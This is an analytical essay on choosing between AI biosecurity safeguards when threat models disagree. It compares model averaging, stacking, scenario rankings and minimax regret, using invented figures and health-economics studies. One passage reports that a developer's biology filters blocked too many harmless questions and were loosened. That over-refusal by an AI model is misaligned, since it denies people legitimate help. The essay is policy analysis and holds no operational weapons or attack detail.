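**break-even weight = B's lead in the expert-acceleration model ÷ (that lead + A's lead in the novice-uplift model)**

Here A is the filter and B is vetting, so the sum is 600 ÷ (600 + 700).

The company doesn't need to know p exactly to make this choice. An adviser who puts p at 0.6 and another who puts it at 0.9 disagree considerably about the threat, but both should choose the filter. Their disagreement would affect the choice only if one put p above 0.46 and the other put it below.

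The break-even weight is only as reliable as the figures used to calculate it. If half the experts whom vetting stops could switch to another AI system, for example, vetting would not lead at any value of p. Screening would lead below p = 0.43 and the filter above it. If screening instead averted 30 more deaths in both models, it would lead between p = 0.45 and p = 0.47. An analyst who has spent weeks estimating p might therefore gain more from spending a few days checking the figures in the table.

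### Why the evidence rarely fixes the weights

The Active Site trial looks like just the kind of evidence that Bayes' theorem needs. Hong and colleagues found that 6.6% of the people without AI finished the core tasks, and that four of the 77 with AI did. Suppose one model holds that AI makes no difference, so each person with AI has a 6.6% chance of finishing. A rival model takes the median forecast from the survey by Parry and colleagues, which was 27%. If everyone has the same chance r and people succeed or fail independently, the probability of exactly four successes is

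**P(4 of 77 | r) = 1,353,275 × r⁴ × (1 − r)⁷³**

where the large number counts the ways to pick four people out of 77. The probability is about 18% if r is 6.6%, and less than one in a million if r is 27%. The result therefore favors "no difference" by about 230,000 to 1. Someone who began with equal weights would end up giving the rival model 0.0004%.

That appears to finish off novice uplift, but most of the force comes from how precise the rival claim is.

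| What the rival model predicts for people with AI | Odds in favor of "no difference" |
|---|---|
| Exactly 27% (median forecast) | 230,000 to 1 |
| Exactly 16% (superforecasters' median) | 67 to 1 |
| Exactly 10% | 3 to 1 |
| Anything from 0% to 54%, all equally likely | 7 to 1 |
| Anything from 0% to 100%, all equally likely | 14 to 1 |

The model that allows anything from 0% to 54% also predicts 27% on average, but the odds against it are only 7 to 1 because its range includes low rates. Extending that range to 100% nearly doubles the odds against it, although the added values are irrelevant to a result near 5%. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) describe the same problem in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*. In their example, a parameter that probably lies between −1 and 1 has a bell-shaped prior with a scale of 10. That prior is already nearly flat over the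 plausible values, so raising the scale to 100 or 1,000 makes almost no practical difference to it, but doing so cuts the model's probability roughly tenfold or a hundredfold.

Steel warns that this sensitivity does not vanish as data accumulate. It is a particular problem for threat models, whose ranges are mostly guesses. An analyst who knows very little about novices, and so sets wide ranges in the novice-uplift model, would reduce that model's weight.

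Using more of the evidence can make the weights even stranger. In the computer-based tasks that Zhang and colleagues set for novices, AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16. A rough calculation from their confidence interval favors a gain of exactly that size over no gain by about 20 million to 1. Of the three threat models in their simplest forms, only the physical-bottleneck model fits both this result and the laboratory trial. If the three began with equal weights, and the novice-uplift model predicted exactly 27% in the laboratory, the bottleneck model would end up with more than 99.999% of the weight and the novice-uplift model with about 99% of the rest. The company, nearly certain after the laboratory trial that p is close to 0, would become nearly certain that it is close to 1.

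Those weights aren't credible, because the three models they compare are oversimplified. For example, none of them allows for bad advice from the AI, which probably caused some of the laboratory failures. A supporter of the novice-uplift model can accept all the trial's results and still expect more from the AI of late 2026, or from someone who keeps trying for a year. METR notes that companies launched four new frontier AI models while the trial was running.

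The median estimate of outbreak risk among the people Parry and colleagues surveyed fell only slightly, much less than it would have under the formula. A small drop seems about right for people who never thought the risk depended on a 27% success rate.

The models also aren't tested equally. METR points out that trials of expert teams working on new designs would be much harder to run than trials of novices, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define. If researchers keep testing novices for this reason, the expert-acceleration model could gain weight mainly because no trial has had a chance to count against it.

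Strong, Oakley and Chilcott (2012) identify the underlying problem in *Managing structural uncertainty in health economic decision models*. To weight whole models by data, the analyst needs observations of what the models are meant to predict. In health economics, these would be the lifetime costs and benefits of each treatment, which researchers almost never have. Data on an intermediate result, such as a drug's effect after two years, can test only some parts of a model. The laboratory trial also gives an intermediate result. It provides evidence about one step of the risk chain, but not about how many people would try or how many deaths a success would cause.

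### What a weight means if no model is true

Bayesian model averaging suits what statisticians call a closed set of models, in which one model is true but the analyst doesn't know which. The threat models are an open set, since nobody thinks any of them describes the world exactly and nobody can write down the one that does. According to Yao and colleagues, averaging over an open set will, with enough data, put all the weight on the model closest to the truth, however far from the truth it is. The bottleneck model's 99.999% is an example of what can go wrong.

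One response is to change what the weight means. Steel prefers to read a prior weight as a belief about which models would be useful proxies for reality. In *Structural and parameter uncertainty in Bayesian cost-effectiveness models*, Jackson, Sharples and Thompson (2010) drop the idea of a true model. They compared implanted defibrillators with drugs for people at high risk of sudden cardiac death, and thought the process behind the patients' histories was too complex for any of their ten models to be true. They proposed weighting each model by the probability that it would predict a new, similar dataset better than the others.

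Either reading works for safeguards only if the model is a good proxy in the right respect, since models that predict the same total harm can recommend different safeguards. To choose between the filter and vetting, it helps to know which model better estimates how much more harm one averts than the other.

### Weights from prediction

Stacking is a way to choose weights by predictive performance. The analyst leaves out one observation, fits every model to the rest, and records how probable each model made the missing observation. After repeating this for all the observations, she looks for the blend of models that would have predicted them best:

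**choose w₁ … w_K to maximize Σᵢ log( Σₖ wₖ × P(yᵢ | all the other data, Mₖ) )**

The weights must be zero or more and add up to 1. They set how much each model contributes to the average and are not probabilities that a model is true. Two wrong models can share the weight indefinitely if their errors offset each other. Yao and colleagues recommend stacking for open sets, based on simulations and real data. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (Le and Clarke, 2016) gives it a Bayesian justification.

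Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compare the two methods in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*. They had a language model write up to 250 candidate models of American counties' yearly losses from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires. They fitted the candidates to 20 counties for each hazard and tested them on ten more.

| Hazard | Largest weight, Bayesian averaging | Two largest weights, stacking | Predictive score, averaging | Predictive score, stacking |
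|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 100% | 76% and 24% | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | 100% | 59% and 41% | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 99.8% | 67% and 33% | −177.922 | −177.897 |

Higher scores are better, and stacking and Bayesian averaging scored almost the same. But for hurricanes and wildfires, they gave the most weight to different models. If those models had recommended different flood walls or building codes, an official would have had almost no reason to prefer one over the other based on predictive accuracy. The test was small, and the researchers deliberately pulled the stacking weights toward the Bayesian ones.

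Stacking can't do much for AI misuse, because it needs a fair number of observations of the outcome, and there have been too few biological attacks. An analyst could stack the threat models on trial results instead, but that would produce the blend that best predicts trials, and the blend would depend on how many trials tested novices and how many tested experts.

### Weights from judgment

That leaves judgment as the main source of weights. Strong and colleagues expect people to find it very difficult to state a probability for a model, because a model is an abstraction that nobody can observe. They follow the usual advice to ask about observable quantities. An analyst might ask each adviser how many of the next ten people caught using AI in a serious attempt to make a biological weapon will have no laboratory training. The answer counts attempts rather than deaths, so it isn't p, but she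 can reason from it and eventually check it.

The choice of advisers can matter as much as what they know. Suppose five advisers put p at 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The average is 0.5, and the filter ranks first. Without the adviser who said 0.9, the average falls to 0.4 and vetting ranks first.

An analyst could give more weight to advisers with good forecasting records. Parry and colleagues identified the 15 respondents who best predicted the laboratory trial's results across 12 questions. Ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none was a virologist. Their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.18% before the results and 0.10% afterward, compared with 0.3% and 0.2% for all respondents. Using only their estimates would cut the estimated risk by nearly half. That change is small compared with the disagreement among the 15, since the middle half of their estimates before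 the results ran from 0.01% to about 0.7%. Skill at predicting what undergraduates do in a laboratory also may not carry over to predicting who would attack.

### The record in health economics

Health economists have had to deal with rival models for longer, because trials of a treatment last a few years but health services need to know its costs and benefits over a lifetime. Jackson, Thompson and Sharples (2009), in *Accounting for uncertainty in health economic decision models by using model averaging*, studied two ways to repair a dangerously swollen artery in the abdomen, either by opening the abdomen or by working from inside the blood vessel. The trial comparing them followed patients for three years on average, so the model had to project the results over the rest of their lives.

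Three assumptions about death rates were in doubt, and including or excluding each one gave eight versions of the model. The researchers weighted the versions by two standard criteria. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) favors models likely to predict new data well. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) approximates the marginal likelihood and penalizes complicated models more heavily, especially in large samples. With about 1,000 patients, the two criteria produced very different weights. The model that included a treatment effect on deaths from heart and circulatory disease had a probability of 80% under AIC and 26% under BIC.

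| Version of the model | Chance that the newer method is worth its cost at £20,000 per healthy year | Cost per healthy year gained |
|---|---|---|
| All three effects included | 1.1% | Costs more and does slightly less good |
| All three effects left out | 52% | £19,800 |
| All eight averaged by AIC | 6.9% | £92,800 |
| All eight averaged by BIC | 35% | £24,900 |

A "healthy year" is a quality-adjusted life year, which counts a year in poor health as less than one. A health service willing to pay £20,000 for a healthy year would reject the newer method under both averages. A service willing to pay £40,000 would reject it under AIC but accept it under BIC, even though both averages use the same patients and the same eight models. Jackson and colleagues prefer AIC because the aim is to predict a complicated reality. They consider BIC better suited to cases where a fairly simple true mechanism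 exists and the aim is to find it.

The researchers did not average over their uncertainty about the death rate after open surgery. In the trial, 5% of patients died within 30 days, but hospital records suggested 8%. A measure of fit can't determine which figure better represents future patients, so the researchers said that weighting the two would take expert judgment. Someone must similarly judge how well the novices in the laboratory trial represent attackers.

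*Model Averaging in the Presence of Structural Uncertainty about Treatment Effects*, by Price, Welton and colleagues, compared four asthma treatments using three randomized trials. The models differed over which changes in a patient's condition the treatments affected. Some of these assumptions changed which treatment looked best, and they had an overwhelming effect on the estimated value of further research. The expected loss from a wrong decision was several hundred times lower in models that restricted which changes a treatment could affect than in a model that let treatments affect all of them.

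In an earlier conference abstract of the same title, Price, Ades and Welton (2009) reported that averaging the models had little effect on which treatment was best but a considerable effect on the value of research. The same could easily happen with safeguards. Averaging may confirm the choice most advisers would have made anyway, and be more useful for deciding how much to spend on checking whether that choice is right.

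### Modeling the error instead

Strong and colleagues propose an alternative that needs only one model. They add an error term for the gap between what the model would predict with perfect inputs and what would really happen:

**true value = model's prediction + structural error**

Guessing the size of that error for a whole model is hard, so they break the model into small calculations. They ask whether each calculation would give the right answer if its inputs were right. If not, they give it its own error term.

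Strong and colleagues tried this on a British model of doctors prescribing exercise. In the original version, the program had a 77% chance of being worth its cost and an average net benefit of £247 a person. They found 48 places where the structure might be wrong and assumed a typical error of about 5% in each. The average stayed at £247, but the chance that the program was worthwhile fell to 66%. Structural error mattered about twice as much as uncertainty about the inputs, and most of it came from the part that calculated how many people would end up in each state of health. When they rebuilt that part so that people gradually gave up exercising, the average net benefit fell to £71 and the chance that the program was worthwhile fell to 59%.

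This could help a company find the weak steps in a single threat model. In the invented example, the filter's figure depends on the assumption that it stops the same share of attackers whatever route they take, and an analyst could add an error term to that step. But errors that are as likely to be positive as negative widen the range around a safeguard's benefit without moving the average, so they usually won't change which safeguard ranks first. The exercise program looked less attractive on average only after the researchers replaced part of the model.

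Small errors also don't turn one threat model into another. To get from the filter's 900 deaths averted to its 100, an analyst would need an error of nearly 90%, and the filter's figure would have to fall just as vetting's rose. She would then be describing a second model. It probably makes more sense to use error terms within each model and weights between them. Yao and colleagues consider it ideal to nest the rivals in one larger model where practical. *A Framework for Addressing Structural Uncertainty in Decision Models* similarly turns structural choices into parameters, then averages the versions with and without each parameter where relevant data exist.

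### Copies and larger stakes

Equal weights depend on how someone has divided up the possibilities, so they are not neutral. With two models at equal weight, the filter averts an average of 500 deaths and vetting 450. Suppose a colleague adds a third model in which specialized design software, rather than a chatbot, speeds up the experts. Its figures for the three safeguards are almost identical to those of the expert-acceleration model. If each model gets a weight of one third, the filter's average falls to 367 and vetting's rises to 533. Vetting now leads, although nobody has learned anything new about novices or experts.

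Data won't correct this, because near-copies fit any evidence about equally well and keep their combined advantage. The simplest remedy is to assign weights to mechanisms first and then divide each mechanism's weight among its versions. Stacking avoids the problem with exact copies, since splitting a model's weight between two copies doesn't change the blend. Jackson and colleagues pass on an older recommendation to choose models that "stake out the corners in the model space", meaning reasonably well-supported models with different consequences. This keeps copies out, but it can also bring in extreme positions that few people hold, and those shouldn't get equal weight just because they are extreme. Advisers' views can also be near-copies if the advisers all trained in the same place or read the same few papers.

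A model can also dominate the average because its stakes are larger. Suppose experts would build a far deadlier weapon, making the total harm in the expert-acceleration model, and the harm each safeguard averts there, ten times larger. Vetting then averts 7,000 deaths in that model and the filter averts 1,000. Vetting averts more deaths on average until p reaches about 0.90, so a company that was 89% confident in the novice-uplift model should still choose vetting. In general, if the stakes in the expert-acceleration model are k times larger, the two safeguards break even when p ÷ (1 − p) equals 6k ÷ 7.

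| Stakes in the expert-acceleration model (invented numbers) | Break-even weight |
|---|---|
| As in the original table | 0.46 |
| 2 times larger | 0.63 |
| 4 times larger | 0.77 |
| 10 times larger | 0.90 |
| 100 times larger | 0.99 |

If experts really would do ten times the damage, the company should pay more attention to them. But the multiplier often rests on the weakest evidence in the analysis, because nobody has seen the weapon in question. Large multipliers also arise easily. In Righetti's model of bioterrorism, letting AI help attackers find more dangerous viruses raised expected deaths almost fourfold. A single guess about severity may therefore decide the company's choice, whether p is 0.5 or 0.7. The company should calculate the break-even weight for several multipliers and check whether its choice changes.

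### Whether averaging hides the disagreement

Critics object that averaging hides what a decision-maker most needs to know, which is how much the models disagree. Steel describes a study of the death penalty in which 20 defensible models gave estimates ranging from 63.6 lives lost per execution to 20.9 lives saved. Averaging them would have hidden this spread, which a report by the US National Academy of Sciences drew on when it concluded that there was no evidence for or against a deterrent effect.

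The objection is a good reason to publish each model's results next to the average, and Jackson and colleagues intend averaging to supplement such results, not replace them. It is a weaker reason not to average at all, because the company still has to choose. If it wants to avert as many deaths as possible, it is acting as though p were below 0.46 if it picks vetting and above 0.46 if it picks the filter. Jackson and colleagues argue that someone who looks at several scenarios and then decides has weighted them informally. Stating the range of p lets other people challenge it. A company that tells the public novices are the main danger but spends its money on vetting would have to explain whether it doubts its own statement or thinks experts would do much more damage.

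The reply doesn't cover every choice, though, because no value of p makes screening the best on average. A company that picks screening can't be relying on a weight, so it must either dispute the figures in the table or want something other than the highest average. For example, it might care most that screening averts at least 400 deaths whichever model is right, while vetting might avert only 200 and the filter only 100.

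## Ranking the safeguards separately under each model

An analyst who doesn't trust any single value of p can instead rank the safeguards separately under each threat model and give the decision-maker every ranking. The rankings must use the same safeguards, costs and measure of harm, so that only the threat model differs. She also records the assumptions each ranking depends on.

| Rank (invented numbers) | Novice-uplift | Expert-acceleration |
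|---|---|---|
| First | A, request filter (900 deaths averted a year) | B, vetted access (700) |
| Second | C, DNA synthesis screening (500) | C, DNA synthesis screening (400) |
| Third | B, vetted access (200) | A, request filter (100) |
| Key assumption | Most novices whom the filter stops can't get the same help from another AI model | Experts who fail vetting can't get equally good AI elsewhere |

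The two rankings are in opposite order. In any pair of safeguards, each beats the other under one of the models, so the company can't rule any out from the rankings alone. Suppose a fourth safeguard cost the same and averted 450 deaths under the novice-uplift model and 350 under the expert-acceleration model. Screening would avert more deaths under both, so a company buying only one safeguard could rule out the fourth without deciding which model to believe.

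Choosing a safeguard takes more information than the rankings give. Ranks leave out the size of the gaps between safeguards, so the analyst should print the harm averted next to each rank. Screening comes second under both models, but it isn't necessarily the best compromise. The rankings also don't show how likely each model is, and a hurried reader may assume the two are equally likely because they are printed side by side.

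Stating the assumptions can help the decision more than the rankings do. If someone released an equally capable AI model with no safeguards, the filter might avert only 225 deaths under the novice-uplift model, and vetting only 350 under the expert-acceleration model. Screening would then rank first under both, so the two advisers could agree on what to buy even if they still disagreed about who the attackers are. It is also much easier to find out whether such an AI model exists than who will attack.

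### Scenario analysis in health economics

Health economists call this method scenario analysis, and they seem to use it because they haven't agreed on an alternative. *Defining and characterising structural uncertainty in decision analytic models* (Bojke, Claxton and colleagues, 2006) reviewed models from a research program of Britain's National Health Service. Modelers commonly admitted that their structures might be wrong but had no clear method for describing that doubt. Many ran the model once for each plausible structure and presented the results as scenarios, which requires no new statistics. *Exploring structural uncertainty in model-based economic evaluations* (2015) lists scenario analysis as one of five approaches. It adds that funding bodies such as Australia's Pharmaceutical Benefits Advisory Committee still gave structural doubt relatively little attention in their guidelines.

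Bojke, Claxton and colleagues object that scenario analysis leaves the decision-maker to judge which structure is credible. A health official given two cost estimates and no guidance may know much less about the disease than the people who built the models. But Bojke and colleagues don't recommend averaging whole models with expert weights either. They would represent the doubt as a parameter in a single model, and in *Characterizing Structural Uncertainty in Decision Analytic Models* they argue that only this can inform a decision to do more research. The two rankings of safeguards indeed can't show how much the company should pay to learn whether novices or experts are the danger, because that depends on how likely each model is. But someone would still have to estimate how likely each value of the parameter is, and for AI misuse that estimate would again be mostly judgment.

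The best defense of scenario analysis is that some of this judgment belongs to the decision-maker. Whether experts are the main danger is a question of fact, but how much evidence to require before acting on that belief is partly a question of values. It depends on whether it would be worse to leave a few dangerous experts unchecked or to make thousands of honest biologists prove who they are. An analyst has no special authority to decide that, whereas a minister or chief executive has to answer for the result. If the analyst lets her own values influence p, the decision-maker may approve a value judgment without noticing.

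Under this defense, the analyst is still responsible for helping with the facts. She can set out the evidence for and against each threat model next to its ranking, without turning that evidence into a weight. The decision-maker should also record which model they relied on and why, so that others can hold them to account for the choice.

### Three estimates of one risk

Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie kept rival risk estimates apart in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. They asked whether money would do more good preventing human extinction from biological weapons or preventing smaller attacks. They had three estimates of the extinction risk:

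- At a 2008 conference in Oxford, participants gave a median estimate of 2% for extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100. The low end of the range, 0.05%, matches their estimate for a natural pandemic.
- An earlier risk assessment put the yearly chance that an accident in American research on dangerous pathogens starts a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to cover the rest of the world. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction, a figure they call somewhat arbitrary.
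- The last estimate extends the pattern of deaths in past terrorism and wars to attacks that kill more than five billion people, and assumes that a tenth of those lead to extinction.

They put each estimate through the same formula:

**cost per life-year saved = C ÷ (N × L × R)**

C is the cost of the measure, N the expected number of such events in a century, L the life-years lost in each, and R the share of the risk that the measure removes. In every case, the measure was to spend about $250 billion over a century bringing the world's health systems up to international standards. They assumed that this would cut the extinction risk by 1% and deaths from smaller attacks by 20%.

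| Source of the estimate | Extinction risk per century | Cost per life-year, future lives counted in full | Cost per life-year, future discounted at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Research on dangerous pathogens | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Pattern of past deaths | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

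Saving a life-year by preventing smaller attacks would cost at least $250,000. When future lives count in full, preventing extinction costs less than a hundredth as much per life-year under all three estimates, even though the highest risk in the table is 12,500 times the lowest.

But all three calculations assume that extinction would eliminate about 10 million billion life-years, nearly all of them from people not yet born. With discounting, the cost stays below $100,000 per life-year only under the survey's estimate. Millett and Snyder-Beattie treat that amount as the limit for reasonable health spending in rich countries. They say that preventing extinction is still more cost-effective than preventing smaller attacks. That is less clear under the pathogen-research estimate, where the cost could reach $16 million, compared with $250,000 to $2.5 million for attacks that kill tens of thousands.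 The comparison is rough because they didn't discount the figures for smaller attacks.

Comparing separate results tests only the assumptions that differ between them. Here, the comparison tested the assumed probability of extinction but not the assumed value of future lives, which mattered at least as much. Similarly, both rankings of safeguards use the same costs for the filter, vetting and screening, so comparing them can't reveal an error in those costs.

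### Known and novel weapons in Anthropic's reports

In its February risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons very low but not negligible, and the risk from novel ones low, with substantial uncertainty. In August it rated both risks low and again stressed its uncertainty about novel weapons, according to a news story on the trading platform Webull.

Between the two reports, Anthropic changed its novel-weapons threshold from AI that could "significantly help" threat actors to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The change took effect on May 26, two days before the company released Claude Opus 4.8. In that model's system card, Anthropic called the change a clarification of what it had always meant, and said its past arguments for why a model fell short of the old threshold would also show that the model fell short of the new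 one.

Critics objected to calling the change a "clarification". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, wrote that the new threshold is strictly harder to cross and that the change weakens the policy. He objected that the new threshold treats a shortage of top specialists as the only barrier that matters. In his view, several barriers add up, and a well-funded state might succeed with second-tier virologists. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that knowing a model fell short of the new threshold doesn't show whether it reached the old one. Anthropic's assurance doesn't address this, because it concerns models that had already fallen short of the old threshold.

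"Strictly harder" is a slight overstatement, because the new threshold also lowered the amount of damage required. An AI system that could replace the specialists needed for a weapon merely comparable to COVID-19 would cross the new threshold but not the old one. Still, the critics are probably right about the cases that matter most now. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says that, according to the August report, the company's models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. That description is close to the old threshold's wording, though it doesn't settle whether the weapons would be damaging enough to meet it.

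The new wording also fits the expert-acceleration model poorly, because AI can speed up a skilled team without replacing its specialists. Anthropic acknowledged in the Opus 4.8 system card that it was uncertain how much AI might speed up weapons development by experts.

Separate verdicts let outsiders see where the evidence is thin. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic's verdict on novel weapons for that later model, but objects that Anthropic has disclosed no outside check of a judgment that may rest on fewer than ten experts. A single rating for all biological and chemical weapons would have made that weakness harder to spot.

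### Whether ratings can divide a budget

The ratings describe the risk that remains after safeguards, so a low rating can mean a weak threat or a strong defense. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's biological filters were off for eleven months on platforms where about 50,000 people gave feedback on its models. The company found no clearly concerning misuse and learned nothing new about the attackers, but it raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low because of the gap in its defenses.

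A budget depends on how much harm the next safeguard would avert, which can lead to a different decision than looking at how much harm remains. Suppose the company in the running example already has the filter, and each further safeguard removes a fixed share of the remaining harm.

| With the filter in place (invented numbers) | Novice-uplift | Expert-acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year that remain | 1,100 | 900 |
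| Further deaths averted by vetting | 110 | 630 |
| Further deaths averted by screening | 275 | 360 |

A rating based on the deaths that remain would be worse under the novice-uplift model. If the company spent its money where the rating was worst, it would buy screening and avert 275 deaths under that model. But vetting would avert 630 deaths under the expert-acceleration model, the largest benefit in the table, even though the rating is better under that model.

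Words like "low" also cover a very wide range. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), cites estimates from the August report that the chance of a catastrophe from novel weapons is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, a 400-fold spread. He also quotes Anthropic's remark that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. By that reckoning, the top of the range, about 0.2% a year, would mean tens of billions of dollars a year, and more if the weapon were worse than COVID-19. That figure would be more useful than the word "low" to someone dividing a budget. Anthropic says it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage when choosing which threats to prioritize, and otherwise reasons informally.

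Anthropic's threshold judgments don't seem to determine which protections it adds. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic added protections against both known and novel weapons for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, although it judged that they had reached only the known-weapons threshold. The essay proposes intermediate warning levels for such cases, based on how far AI has eased particular bottlenecks.

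A risk rating leaves out a safeguard's drawbacks and expense, which also affect these decisions. In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because they stopped too many harmless questions, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. It kept the blocks on dual-use work such as virology. By November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described filters for the general public alongside vetted access for biomedical organizations. A company that can afford both safeguards still has to decide how much to spend on each.

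### Signs of misuse

Separate rankings are easy to abuse, because each one can be accurate while the set misleads. A reader should look for three things:

- **One scenario quietly becomes the default.** An analyst might call the novice-uplift ranking the "base case" and put the expert-acceleration ranking in an appendix. Most readers would come away thinking that the filter won. She has in effect put p above the break-even weight without defending it. A default is acceptable if she explains why that model deserves to be one.
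- **The analyst chose the scenarios after seeing the results.** Someone who wanted to sell DNA screening could show only the versions in which attackers can switch to an unprotected AI model. Screening would come first under both threat models, and the agreement would look like strong evidence. To guard against this, the analyst can list the scenarios before she estimates anything and report any that she later drops.
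- **The same safeguard has different costs in different scenarios.** Suppose the analyst assumes cheap document checks for novices but interviews for experts, which double the price of vetting. For the same money, vetting would then avert 350 deaths under the expert-acceleration model, and screening, at 400, would overtake it. If catching experts really does take interviews, vetting with interviews is a different safeguard and needs its own place in both rankings.

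## Choosing a safeguard that does acceptably under every model

Decision theorists have several rules for finding a robust safeguard, and most of them need no weights. *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* (Cai, 2020) presents such rules as a way for policymakers to reach a single answer when they have no probabilities. However, the rules often give different answers. Here are three that judge each safeguard by its worst result.

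| Deaths a year (invented numbers) | Filter | Vetting | Screening | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest averted under either model | 100 | 200 | 400 | Screening |
| Most remaining under either model | 1,100 | 1,800 | 1,500 | Filter |
| Largest regret under either model | 600 | 700 | 400 | Screening |

### Deaths averted and deaths remaining

Under the maximin rule, the analyst chooses the option whose worst result across the models is best. Measured by deaths averted, that option is screening, which averts at least 400 deaths a year whichever model is right.

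She could just as easily apply the worst-case rule to residual harm, since the company presumably wants as few people as possible to die. She would then pick the filter, which would leave at most 1,100 deaths a year. The choice of measure doesn't matter when she averages the models, because the safeguard that averts the most deaths on average also leaves the fewest. It matters for the worst case because the baseline is 2,000 deaths a year under the novice-uplift model and 1,000 under the other. All three safeguards therefore leave the most deaths under the novice-uplift model, so minimizing the worst case means picking whichever works best against novices.

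Changing only the baselines can make any of the three safeguards rank first. Each safeguard averts the same number of deaths in every row of this table.

| Deaths without safeguards, novice-uplift and expert-acceleration (invented numbers) | Most remaining with filter | With vetting | With screening | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 and 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,800 | 1,500 | Filter |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 900 | 800 | 600 | Screening |
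| 2,000 and 3,000 | 2,900 | 2,300 | 2,600 | Vetting |

This is misleading because the baseline is among the least certain numbers in the analysis and may include deaths that no safeguard on the list could prevent. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, warn energy planners about the same problem. If Britain might switch to hydrogen heating, a planner who minimized the largest possible cost could end up choosing how many power stations to build based on the price of hydrogen pipes.

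Residual harm is still the right measure if society couldn't absorb harm above some level, such as more patients than hospitals could treat. The analyst then has to include the baseline in the decision and defend it.

Maximin also makes little use of evidence. The statistician Leonard Savage called the rule "ultrapessimistic" because it can lead people to act as if they knew nothing, however much they learn (cited in Manski 2019, *Econometrics for Decision Making*). If the Active Site trial cut a company's confidence in the novice-uplift model from 90% to 10%, the company would still choose the same safeguard under maximin unless the trial also changed the figures in the table or ruled the model out.

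### Regret

Regret is how much worse a choice does in one model than the best choice for that model:

**regret = most harm any available safeguard averts in the model − harm this safeguard averts in the model**

| Regret in deaths a year (invented numbers) | Filter | Vetting | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice-uplift | 0 | 700 | 400 |
| Expert-acceleration | 600 | 0 | 300 |
| Largest | 600 | 700 | 400 |

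Minimax regret means choosing the safeguard whose largest regret across the models is smallest. Here that is screening, which under each model averts at most 400 fewer deaths than that model's best safeguard. The baselines don't affect this result, because they cancel out when the analyst subtracts one safeguard's figure from another's.

For the same reason, a disaster that no safeguard can do much about has little effect on the rule's ranking. Suppose a third model predicts 50,000 deaths a year, of which the filter would avert 50, vetting 60 and screening 55. An analyst minimizing the largest residual harm would choose vetting because it averts a few more of those deaths, however it performed under the other models. Minimax regret would still rank screening first, because the third model would add regrets of no more than 10.

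Maximin and minimax regret agree only in special cases, though people sometimes confuse them, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026). *Structural models for policy-making* (Eisenhauer, Gabler and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which they differ. Depending on an uncertain number, a risky policy yields between about 6 and 69 units of benefit, and a steady policy between about 16 and 24. The steady policy is better under maximin because its minimum is higher. The risky policy is better under minimax regret because it can be at most 18 units worse than the steady policy, whereas the steady policy can be as much as 52 units worse than the risky one.

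Anderson and Zachary also compared the rules by simulation, drawing random costs between 0 and 1 for three options in two equally likely scenarios. Minimizing the largest cost gave an average cost of 0.343, and minimax regret gave 0.329. The lowest possible average, which a planner could reach by weighting the scenarios equally, is 0.325. Minimax regret was only 0.004 above that minimum, but the scenarios were equally likely, which suits a rule that treats all scenarios alike.

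As Manski points out, "regret" is shorthand for how far a choice falls short of the best one. Screening's regret of 400 means 400 more deaths than under the best safeguard. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) objects that sparing decision-makers discomfort is a poor basis for a decision, but this takes the word "regret" too literally.

### How an option nobody chooses can change the result

Suppose a fourth safeguard, D, averts 1,300 deaths a year under the novice-uplift model and none under the expert-acceleration model.

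| Options on the list (invented numbers) | Filter's largest regret | Vetting's | Screening's | D's | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, vetting, screening | 600 | 700 | 400 | – | Screening |
| The same three and D | 600 | 1,100 | 800 | 700 | Filter |
| Filter and screening only | 300 | – | 400 | – | Filter |

D raises the best result under the novice-uplift model from 900 to 1,300, so screening's regret there rises from 400 to 800. The filter's regret there rises from 0 to 400, which is still less than its 600 under the expert-acceleration model. The company therefore switches from screening to the filter, even though it doesn't buy D and neither safeguard's performance has changed.

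The last row shows that screening's original win also depended on vetting being an option, though the company didn't choose it. If lawyers had ruled out vetting at the start, the filter would have come first.

This behavior violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option shouldn't change the choice unless the new option is chosen. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (Zachary, 2016) calls the property "dubious".

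People can also manipulate minimax regret by adding a decoy option. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the single best in some scenario, a decoy with the right outcomes can always make minimax regret choose it. For example, a filter company could get its filter chosen by proposing any safeguard that averts between 1,100 and 1,500 deaths under the novice-uplift model and fewer than 100 under the expert-acceleration model. But the proof allows decoys with any outcomes, including ones no real safeguard could achieve. To put vetting first, a decoy would have to avert more than 1,100 deaths under the expert-acceleration model, where only 1,000 people die.

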